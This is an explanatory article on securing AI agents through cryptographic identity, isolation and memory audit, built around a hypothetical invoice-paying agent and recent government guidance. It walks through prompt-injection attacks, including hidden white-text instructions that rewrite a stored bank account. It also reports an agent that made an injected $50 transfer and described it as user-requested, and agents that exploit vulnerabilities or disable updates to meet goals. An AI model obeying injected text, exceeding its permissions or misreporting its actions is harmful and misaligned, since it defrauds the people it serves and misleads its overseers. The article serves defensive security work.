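# Cryptographic identity, runtime isolation and memory audit for AI agents

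## What an AI agent consists of and what there is to secure

Cryptographic identity, runtime isolation and memory audit are three kinds of security control for AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools such as an email reader, a web browser or a payment service. Cryptographic identity lets other computers verify which agent is making a request. Runtime isolation limits the files, networks and services that the agent's code can reach. A memory audit checks what entered the agent's stored memory, where it came from, how it changed and which actions it affected.

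Agents raise security problems of their own because they act with someone else's authority and nobody has written down their steps in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares them with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can request a fixed set of permissions for it. An agent receives its task in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so the permissions it should have depend on the task and can change with the user's next instruction.

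### One payment, from email to memory

A hypothetical accounts agent at a mid-sized company reads supplier emails, remembers suppliers' bank details and prepares payments, which someone in the finance team releases in a batch each Friday. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the accounts agent would run on much the same cycle.

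A new paper supplier emails an invoice for £4,200. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the text of the email. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the supplier's file from memory. The model cannot open files itself, so it writes the request as text in a format the harness recognises, and the harness looks for the file. The harness appends the result (no such file exists yet) to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then requests a payment of £4,200 to the account number on the invoice. The harness submits the payment to the bank's service and appends the bank's reply. On the next pass, the model requests a memory write to save a short file with the supplier's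 name and account number. On the last pass, it writes a message for the finance team and requests no more tool calls, which ends the cycle.

A month later a second invoice arrives, and the agent starts a new session with none of the earlier text in its prompt. The model requests the supplier's file, the harness returns it, and the model takes the account number from it. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes this arrangement. The model sends requests to view, create, edit or delete files, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. The files persist between sessions. When a developer switches the feature on, Anthropic's service also adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. Nobody rereads the original invoice, so if the account number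 in the file is wrong, the second payment and every later one go to the wrong account.

### The parts of the agent

The model is the hardest part of an agent for security engineers to build on. They normally try to keep a system's trusted core small and predictable so that they can be certain what it will refuse to do. An agent's trusted core includes the model, which, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, can produce different outputs from the same prompt. The harness is conventional code that engineers can inspect and test. A rule that must always hold, such as a limit on the size of a payment, belongs in the harness or in the bank's service, because a model given the rule in its instructions will follow it only with some probability.

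The runtime is the environment in which the harness and the agent's code execute. It often includes a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. A sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. In Codex, according to Bolin, it applies to the built-in tool for running commands. Tools provided through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, must enforce their own limits. Similarly, an accounts agent could run its calculations in a sandbox while its payment tool operates outside it.

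Credentials are the secrets that give the agent access to the mailbox and the bank, and where they are stored affects how easily an attacker can steal them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the session's records, the sandbox and the credentials in one container. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain the credentials, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. In the later design, the credentials for external tools stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When the model requests a call to one of these tools, a separate proxy program fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the harness nor the model's code ever holds the secret.

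An agent's memory consists of working context and stored memory. Working context is the text in the current prompt. The context window, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), limits its size. When a long task nearly fills the window, the harness compacts, or shortens, the conversation. Codex does this through an OpenAI service whose output includes an encrypted item, so the people running the agent can't read part of what carries over. Stored memory, such as the supplier's file, outlasts the session. Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, says that the software loads stored notes at the start of each conversation and that the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. This matters for security because a stored note returns as ordinary prompt text with no special standing.

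In Anthropic's design, the session log is an append-only list of everything that happened, kept outside the context window. Compaction can remove an email from the context window while the log keeps it, so an email's presence in the log does not show that the model still had it in context when it requested a payment.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the second invoice contains an extra line, in white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks, that the account number on file should be replaced, and that finance has already approved the change. If the model complies, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction when it should treat that text as information. The attacker needs only the address of a mailbox that the agent reads, not a password or access to the company's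 systems. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, describes nearly the same attack on an invoice-processing assistant. It adds that employees cannot be relied on to verify invoice details at scale, so the Friday release is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

Prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that problem because databases can handle commands and data separately. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as untrusted or train the model to prioritize the company's instructions. Both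 measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the email.

In a payment test that *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reproduces, a user asked an agent to pay a bill, and text inside the bill called for a separate $50 transfer first. The agent sent the $50, describing it as something the user had requested, and then turned to the bill. An attack can also succeed without visibly changing the agent's plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "correction" changes the total, so the agent picks the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount.

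Recent models resist many such attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, includes a scenario in which an attacker who controls a vendor's email tries to get an agent to rate the vendor as safe. The attack worked in 1 of 15 runs against Claude Opus, in none against GPT-5.4 and in 2 against Gemini. An attacker who controlled the content of an invoice and tried to inflate a purchase order failed in all 45 runs. Results varied widely with the setting, though. An attacker who claimed a game master's authority over an agent selling game items succeeded against Gemini in 9 of 15 runs. The samples are also small. An attack with a true success rate of one in six would still fail in all 15 runs about 6% of the time. A real attacker can also keep sending emails, and at a success rate of 1% per email, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

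An agent that ignored every instruction from anyone but its user could not do its job. Suppliers do change banks, for example, and they announce it by email. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a harmful injection differs from a legitimate adjustment in where the triggering text came from and how far it changes the task. They add that current agents have no good way to establish the source of an instruction.

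In this kind of misuse, someone uses a trusted program to do something they don't have the authority to do themselves. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from both the user and the system and had no way to keep the two apart.

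The accounts agent fits the description closely. The attacker may send an email but may not move the company's money. The agent may read the email and prepare the payment, so the attacker's text reaches the bank through the agent's permission. Hardy's remedy was a system that would give the compiler a separate, unforgeable reference for each file, so that a user's request could draw only on the user's own access. David C doubts that an equally clean remedy exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code. He cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an accounts agent session that reads supplier emails could draft an invoice entry but could not access the stored bank details. A person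 or a separate process would have to confirm each change to those details, which seems a reasonable loss of automation.

### Cryptographic building blocks

Controls on identity and memory rely on a few standard techniques.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in an account number gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A company that keeps the hash of the supplier's file in a safe place can later tell whether someone has edited the file, but not whether the account number was right to begin with.

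A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares freely. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice. The owner uses the private key to produce a digital signature on a message. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

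A public key is just a number, so the bank needs some reason to connect it with the accounts agent. A certificate, signed by an issuer the bank already trusts, provides one by stating that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. Its reliability depends on how carefully the issuer checked that the key belonged to that name.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. Software sends the token with each request, and a thief who copies it can use it too. Proof of possession prevents this by tying the token to a key pair. The agent must use the private key to sign fresh data with each request, such as the request's details and the time, and a thief who has only the token cannot produce that signature.

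### What a valid credential leaves open

These techniques work well against theft and impersonation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with partners in four other countries, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. But an attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its credentials. Suppose the white text leads the model to request a payment to the attacker's account. The harness signs the request with the agent's own private key, and the bank correctly finds a current certificate, a token that permits payments and a matching signature. The email that led the model to write the request is not one of the signature check's three inputs, so the result is the same as it would be for an honest payment. Anthropic's vault does not help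 either, since the proxy attaches the genuine credential to whatever call the model requests.

The records also look normal afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. Because every action is taken under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs appear legitimate and the company is slow to notice. Stored memory can also delay the effect of an attack. If the injected line changed only the supplier's file, the fraudulent payment may come a month later, in a session whose emails are all genuine.

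An investigator looking at that payment would have three questions. Which agent made it, for which company and on whose authority? Which accounts, files and networks could the agent reach? What stored information shaped the payment, and where did that information come from?

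## Government guidance of 2026 and the case for a security baseline

Two official efforts in 2026 addressed these questions for organisations in general. In May, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which contains the procurement scenario. Over the year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked out how organisations should identify agents and decide what they may do. Both efforts cover identity in detail, but they include less on isolation and very little on memory.

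### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and relying on that answer from then on.
- Behaviour risks include harmful shortcuts. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
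- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let an error in one component spread to others.
- Accountability risks concern the difficulty of working out afterwards which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The procurement scenario illustrates the first category. The company gives its agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust it implicitly, which adds to the damage when the attacker takes over that agent. Several of the agencies' recommendations would have interrupted the attack. A permission check on every request could have refused contract changes that the current task did not call for. Separate agents for reading and paying would have limited what the attacker could take over, and a person would have had to approve large payments.

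On identity, the agencies want developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry. Agents should present a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call and use credentials that expire when the job ends. They should not be able to change their own permissions. When one agent delegates work to another, the grant should have an expiry time and leave a record.

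The agencies also recommend mutual TLS for all calls that agents make to services or to each other. In this protocol, both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. The agencies say this ensures non-repudiation, which means that the sender of a request cannot later deny having sent it. That overstates what the protocol does, because it uses signatures only to set up the connection and then protects the messages with secret keys that both ends hold. The bank would know that a payment request came from the accounts agent, but it could not prove this to a court from the protected messages, because it could have produced them itself. A signature on the payment request would be much better evidence, and the agencies recommend signed commands in a separate list.

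In their section on isolation, the agencies recommend segmenting the environment so that failures stay contained, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and giving agents no write access to logs. They support segmentation with another scenario, in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, uses permissions that the agent checked at start-up, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Elsewhere they recommend sandboxes for testing and restricted access in the early phases of a deployment. They do not specify which network addresses an agent should be able to reach or how strong a sandbox should be, so a company could follow the advice with anything from a container to a separate machine.

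The agencies recommend that organisations log exchanges between agents, tool calls, changes of privilege and the information that an agent retrieves. Independent monitoring systems should compare the agent's own reports with the system logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log before the agent acts on it. Such a review would help in a scenario where an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system. The agencies acknowledge that thorough logging produces large, often repetitive records in which useful information is hard to find.

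The guidance treats memory mainly as a source of risk, because the harness copies stored text into the prompt. The agencies list "memory interactions" among the things to monitor, but they do not recommend who may write to memory, how long an entry should last or how to trace an entry to its source. A company that followed the guidance would know that its accounts agent had read the supplier's file before the second payment. Its logs might also show that the agent had changed the file a month earlier, after reading a particular email. But the agencies do not ask companies to connect the two events, or to keep the logs long enough to do so.

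### NIST's questions, warnings and tenets

NIST began with a consultation on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, dated 5 February 2026. The paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. It asked how a company should identify an agent and what information the identity should include. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper also asked whether an identity should be permanent or tied to a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke an agent's credentials.

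ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* also lists auditing and prompt injection among NIST's topics. NIST excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored documents and adds them to a model's prompt, probably to leave out systems that only look things up and answer questions. But stored memory often reaches an agent's prompt in much the same way, so the exclusion removed one obvious way to raise the subject of memory.

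Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, put the number of responses at around 650 in a conference talk that Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* covers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August by Galluzzo and Bill Fisher, draws on those responses to describe what organisations were doing wrong:

- People give agents their own passwords, so nobody can separate the person's actions from the agent's.
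- They equip agents with API keys, which are secrets that open a service to any program that sends them, and leave the keys in configuration files and logs.
- They grant broad access where a narrow permission would do.
- They run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, with everything those accounts can reach.

Fisher and Galluzzo argue that many of the remedies already exist in standards such as SPIFFE, which gives identities to running programs, and OAuth, which issues limited access tokens. They are less definite about isolation, writing that agents on a user's own computer need a hardened harness and "might also" run in a sandbox. The post does not mention agent memory.

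On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and the organisation should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what the agent may do should be separate from how it decides what to try. The system should record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

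### The argument for controls outside the model

The agencies and NIST make much the same argument. The model will follow some injected instructions, and the harm then depends on what the agent's credentials and runtime allow. Conventional software can set those limits. For example, a payment service can reject every transfer above £5,000, regardless of what was in the prompt.

Records also have to come from software that the agent cannot edit, because a model that has followed a false instruction may give a false account of what it did, as happened with the $50 transfer. NIST concluded that "guardrails alone are insufficient", as quoted by Biometric Update. Some people in the industry seem to agree. *As AI world debates security, NVIDIA releases open source tools for agents* (Johnson, 2026) reports an expert's view that Nvidia's September release of open-source tools for securing agents'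 runtimes reflected a recognition that training models to behave safely was not enough.

External limits on an agent are useful even when there is no attacker. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability or use forgotten credentials to achieve its goal. The agent can then do more than its permissions allow, which is a reason to restrict what it can reach as well.

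A sceptic could answer that recent models already resist many injected instructions, and a company might reasonably ask how much engineering the remaining risk deserves. The company can easily test whether the payment service refuses a £5,001 payment, but it can't measure how its model will respond to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Outside limits, however, treat a fraudulent payment the same as an honest one of the same size. The accounts agent needs permission to pay £4,200 to an honest supplier's new account, and that permission would also let it pay £4,200 to a fraudster's. A spending limit caps each loss, but the cap can't be lower than the largest payment the agent has to make without help.

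### How each control fails without the others

Suppose the company gives the accounts agent its own certificate but takes no other precautions. The agent runs on a finance employee's laptop. Injected text leads the model to search the employee's files, where it finds a password for the payroll system and uses it. The login looks like the employee's, and the payroll system never checks the agent's certificate. Identity systems also depend on their signing keys staying secret. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which intruders used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

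Now suppose the company relies on isolation. The agent runs in a sandbox that can reach only the mailbox and the bank, but it uses the finance team's shared login. The fraudulent payment still goes through because the sandbox has to allow access to the bank. The bank's log shows the team's account, and FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log cannot show whether an employee or an agent acted. The company also can't cut off the agent's access without cutting off the team's.

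According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May said that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent may still have access to other tools and services. They suggested containing the agent by revoking its credentials and permissions, which is practical only if it has its own credentials.

If good records are the company's only protection, it finds out about the fraud after the money has gone, and it may not find out at all if the agent can edit those records.

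A company that uses both identity and isolation can still have false data in an agent's memory. Suppose it notices the fraudulent payment, revokes the agent's certificate, deletes the sandbox and starts a clean copy of the agent with a new certificate. The new agent opens the same supplier file and pays the attacker again. To prevent this, someone has to find the false entry and everything the agent derived from it. According to Biometric Update, NIST advises combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions to address confused-deputy attacks. These measures govern what the agent may do, but they would not correct the account number in the supplier file.

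### Whether the guidance amounts to a baseline

None of these documents sets a security baseline in the usual sense of a minimum set of controls that every system of a certain kind must have and that an assessor can check.

| Document | Identity | Isolation | Memory audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance, May | Recommends in detail | Recommends in outline | Recommends monitoring "memory interactions"; has nothing on provenance | Voluntary guidance |
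| NIST concept paper, February | Asks for comments | Not among its main topics | Asks about auditing agents in general | Draft for comment |
| NIST post, August | Recommends | Offers a sandbox as an option | Omits | Blog post |
| NIST tenets, October | Recommends | Not in Biometric Update's summary | Recommends a tamper-evident log of actions; memory is not in the summary | Principles for a future guide |

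The agencies present their advice as "recommended best practices" and say in a disclaimer that it is general. They make more than 100 recommendations and do not rank them, so a company with a small budget has no obvious place to start. An appendix of "prerequisites" comes closest to a minimum standard. It includes least privilege, sandboxed infrastructure and credentials that expire when a job ends, but nothing on memory. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that prepares payments would arguably fall outside that advice, however well the company secured it.

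According to Biometric Update, NIST is looking for "baseline requirements for agentic trust", starting with ways to tell agents from people and establish who delegated authority to an agent. Galluzzo said in his talk that standards are normally much more mature when his colleagues begin this kind of work. The tenets will guide a series of demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with example implementations.

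NIST and two of the six agencies, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the firmest official advice on isolation separately, on 16 October. Their document sets out ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices call for single-use infrastructure, strict lists of permitted network addresses and a monitored gateway for traffic. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

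These practices are also voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They treat an action caused by prompt injection as one the agent was instructed to take, so the fraudulent supplier payment would not count as a "control incident". In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder objects that the practices call for monitoring the model, harness, host and network but leave out identity, the layer through which a deployed agent acts.

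OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, gives memory more prominence. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which the six agencies list as further reading, has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning. The document describes risks but is not binding.

A baseline for identity looks achievable soon. The six agencies and NIST agree that each agent should have its own identity, only the access its task needs and credentials that expire, and an assessor could check all three. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also recommends short-lived identities and audit trails. The agencies would still have to specify how strict isolation must be, and they have not yet described what an assessor should look for when checking memory.

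### Adoption, cost and approval fatigue

The available figures on adoption come from companies that sell identity software. Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026) reports research by one of them, SailPoint, in which 79% of enterprises had agents in production and 2% had identity controls designed for agents. SailPoint calls this a 40:1 gap. In the same research, 24% of enterprises said they govern the security of their agents, so the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a control designed for agents. It is plausible that deployment has run ahead of security, but the exact ratio is less reliable.

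The engineering work required is one reason for the delay. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports on a survey of developers and senior leaders by Okta, another identity company. More than three-quarters of the North American respondents said their companies had agents in production or were building them, but only 22.1% of those companies were moving at their intended speed. Respondents blamed identity systems that could not support agents and a shortage of engineering capacity. Engineering teams in the region spent roughly 14% of their time on customer sign-in and access systems. That figure covers identity work for all customers, so it doesn't measure how much work securing an agent would add.

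NIST says that companies can build on standards they already use, and that old weaknesses will do more damage once agents operate at scale. Fisher and Galluzzo write that the secure path will also have to be the easy one for consumers, or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents. The six agencies suggest that organisations first consider whether a task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk.

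These controls are still needed when a person approves each action. The six agencies recommend human approval where an error would have serious consequences, but NIST warns against relying on it too heavily. It compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which an attacker sends someone repeated login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. Users can similarly get into the habit of clicking "allow" when an agent asks for permission all day. Careless approvals also make the log misleading, because it records that a person authorised an action they may not have considered.

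The accounts agent makes two or three tool calls for each invoice. At 100 invoices a week, requiring a person to approve every call would produce 200 to 300 requests. Requiring approval only for changes to a supplier's bank details might produce two or three, which the finance team could review properly. The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

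Another response to approval fatigue is the "flight plan", in which the user approves a list of the agent's intended actions once, at the start. This reduces interruptions, but the user may approve steps without seeing the data they depend on. For example, the step "Pay the invoice to the account on file" reads the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or to an attacker.

People do seem to want some control over what AI does for them. In Okta's survey, only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them or handle routine tasks, but more than half were willing to use it for most purposes if they could approve or undo an action. An undo option takes less attention than an approval request, since people use it only when they notice a mistake, but it works poorly for bank transfers, which are often hard to reverse. For the accounts agent,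 approval would be most useful just before it replaces a supplier's account number in memory. The approver would first phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

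## Certificates and delegated tokens inside one organisation

A payment service can apply approval rules only if it can identify who approved a payment and which agent is requesting it. In some companies it can identify neither, because agents use people's logins. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, reports in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to email and document stores as one of the partners, and that some insurers' AI agents decide claims under a human adjuster's login.

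Using two kinds of credential together avoids this. A workload identity identifies the running agent, much as a staff pass identifies an employee. A delegated token shows whose authority the agent is using and for what purpose.

Suppose Maria, who works in accounts payable, asks the accounts agent to deal with the paper supplier's £4,200 invoice. The company uses separate agents to read invoices and pay them, so the accounts agent reads the invoice and hands the payment to a sub-agent, the payment agent. This sub-agent sends a request to the company's payment service, which holds it until payments are released on Friday.

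### How SPIRE identifies a running agent

A program that logs in with a password must store it, and anyone who copies it can log in too. Moving the password to a secure store doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program then needs a credential for the store. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that removes the need for this starting secret. SPIRE, the software that implements it, identifies the requesting program using information about it from the machine and the operating system.

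Each program has a name that looks like a web address. The accounts agent's might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-agent`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, which covers all the company's systems, and the company chooses the path after it.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs identities and a local program on every machine where workloads run. SPIRE's name for the local program is also "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI, so "helper" is less confusing. The accounts agent gets its identity in five steps:

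1. An administrator writes a registration entry on the server. According to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, the entry contains the program's name, the conditions a process must meet to receive that name, and the helper that may request it. The conditions might be a certain user account and the hash of a certain container image.
2. The helper proves to the server that it runs on one of the company's machines. The server can check this with the cloud provider, with the system that manages the company's containers, or with a security chip in the machine. The helper then receives an identity of its own.
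3. The accounts agent's harness asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only on that machine. It sends no password. Evertrust, a seller of certificate software, explains that the operating system tells the helper which process is calling, and the helper looks up that process's user account, container and image.
4. The helper compares these facts with the registration entries. If they match, the server signs an identity document called an SVID, which is either a certificate or a signed token.
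5. SPIRE replaces the SVID with a new one, and a new key pair, before the old one expires.

A malicious program on the same machine can't get the accounts agent's identity just by requesting it, because it runs from a different image or under a different user account. An attacker who controls the operating system could bypass this check, since the helper relies on what the operating system reports. Evidence from the machine's hardware can make such an attack harder.

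Frequent renewal also gives the company a regular chance to withdraw an identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how existing standards can apply to agents, and calls for reassessing the agent and its surroundings at each renewal. If an administrator removes the registration entry, the agent gets no new SVID, and its access ends when the current one expires.

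Once the payment agent and the payment service both have certificates, they can connect through mutual TLS, in which each checks the other's certificate. This works well for a direct connection. But many companies put proxies or load balancers between their programs, and these often end one secure connection and start another. The payment service may then receive only the proxy's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents in this position also sign each request, so that the service can still verify who sent it.

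An SVID is good evidence that a particular program started from an approved image on an approved machine. The image hash covers the harness's code but not the email in the prompt, the supplier's file or a model that runs on another company's servers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes this as authenticating the container and not the content. The approach is practical enough that Block, a payments company, runs SPIFFE with OAuth in production, according to the same paper.

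### How Maria's authority reaches the payment service

The SVID identifies the payment agent, but the payment service must also verify that the agent is working for Maria. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access, makes this possible. Maria signs in on a web page and approves the access that the accounts agent requests, without sharing her password with the agent. The company's authorization server, which issues OAuth tokens, then sends the agent a short code. The agent uses its SVID to prove its identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.

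If the accounts agent passed this token to the payment agent, the payment agent would have more access than it needs, and the logs would not show which agent was acting. OAuth token exchange avoids both problems. An agent sends the authorization server its current token, proves its own identity, and specifies which service it needs to call and what it needs to do there. The server replies with a new, narrower token.

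Maria's request produces three tokens. The accounts agent receives the accounts token when Maria gives her approval at 10:00. It exchanges that for a hand-off token at 10:02, to use when it calls the payment agent. The payment agent exchanges the hand-off token for a payment token at 10:03. The main fields are:

| Field | Accounts token | Hand-off token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Maria | Maria | Maria |
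| Actor | Accounts agent | Accounts agent | Payment agent, with the accounts agent nested inside |
| Audience (`aud`) | Gateway to the finance systems | Payment agent | Payment service |
| Permissions | S₀: read invoices; prepare payments of up to £5,000 to approved suppliers | S₁: prepare payments of up to £5,000 to the paper supplier | S₂: prepare one payment of £4,200 to the paper supplier |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:30 | 10:07 | 10:07 |

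The subject is the person whose authority the agents are using, and the actor is the program using it. Kasselman and colleagues would put the accounts agent's name in the accounts token's `client_id` field, while the Coalition for Secure AI puts the agent in the `act` field that token exchange uses. Either way, the payment service can tell Maria's own payments from those an agent prepared for her. A token that named only Maria would hide the agent's part, just as a shared password does.

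A token's audience is the service that should accept it. If an attacker steals the hand-off token and sends it to the payment service, the service should refuse it because the token's audience is the payment agent.

The payment token's actor field identifies the payment agent, which is making the request, and contains a second actor field identifying the accounts agent, which called the payment agent. A longer chain would add more layers. Under the token exchange standard, the inner names are for information only, and a service should base its decision on the subject and the current actor. The payment service will therefore not refuse the request just because the accounts agent's name appears in the inner field. If the company no longer trusts the accounts agent, it has to stop the chain at the authorization server.

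The permissions follow the rule of attenuation. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the sets of requests that each token allows, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

where ⊇ means "contains". Everything in S₂ is also in S₀, so the payment agent can't use the payment token for anything outside Maria's original grant. If the payment agent asks for a token that allows a £6,000 payment, the authorization server compares the request with S₁ and refuses. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that a grant must stay within the permissions of the person who makes it, so Maria can't give an agent a right that she doesn't have. Expiry follows the same principle in the example, since the payment token doesn't outlast the hand-off token.

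The authorization server must make this comparison, which is easy for amounts and harder for labels. Any payment below £4,200 is also below £5,000, but software can't tell from the names alone whether "payments.prepare" is narrower than "finance.write". Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons. A single company can list its own permissions and specify which ones include others, which takes work but doesn't require a new protocol.

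The payment service should also apply its own rules. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example of an invoice agent, the service accepts a payment only if the agent has the invoice role, the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000 (the example gives no currency), the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. An attacker who tricked the authorization server into issuing an overly broad token would still have to pass these checks.

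### Tying a token to its holder and to one payment

An ordinary OAuth access token is a bearer token, so a thief who found the payment token in a log file could use it until 10:07. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this. The payment agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for the token, and the authorization server ties the token to that key. With every request to the payment service, the agent sends a short proof, signed with its private key, that includes the type of request, its destination address, the time and a unique number. The payment service checks that the signature matches the key in the token and that the proof is recent.

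DPoP offers less protection when the attacker controls the payment agent's machine. Even if the private key is stored in a chip and can't be extracted, the attacker can use the chip to sign. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and the account number. Encryption protects the body in transit, but a compromised proxy that decrypts the request could change the account number before passing it on. Kasselman and colleagues include another method, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the agent also signs a hash of the body, so changing even one digit of the account number would make the signature invalid.

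Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let an agent specify in detail what it wants permission to do. A traditional OAuth scope is a short label such as "propose:payments", which doesn't include an amount or a payee. The agent can instead send a structured description of a single payment of £4,200 to a named supplier at a given account number. The authorization server can then issue a token for exactly that payment, which is how the company would express S₂.

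The same details make approval more useful, because the authorization server can send them to Maria's phone and wait for her answer before it issues the token. Kasselman and colleagues say that clicking "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough, and that approval has to produce a grant from the authorization server. This rule is sensible because a hijacked harness could show Maria one payment and request another. Otsuka and colleagues object that the messaging standard Kasselman's group suggests can't keep up with the number of actions that agents take. That would be a serious problem if Maria had to approve every tool call, but much less of one if she approves only changes of bank details.

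Transaction Tokens, which are still a draft, protect a request after it reaches the payment service. The service may use separate programs to check the supplier, record the payment and send it to the bank. If these programs pass the payment agent's access token between them, a copy could end up in a log or a crash report, and someone who finds it might use it to request a larger payment. To avoid this, the service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which contains the amount, information about the caller and a unique identifier. Nobody can use the transaction token as an access token or with different payment details. NIST sees this work as one way to narrow permissions along a chain of people and agents.

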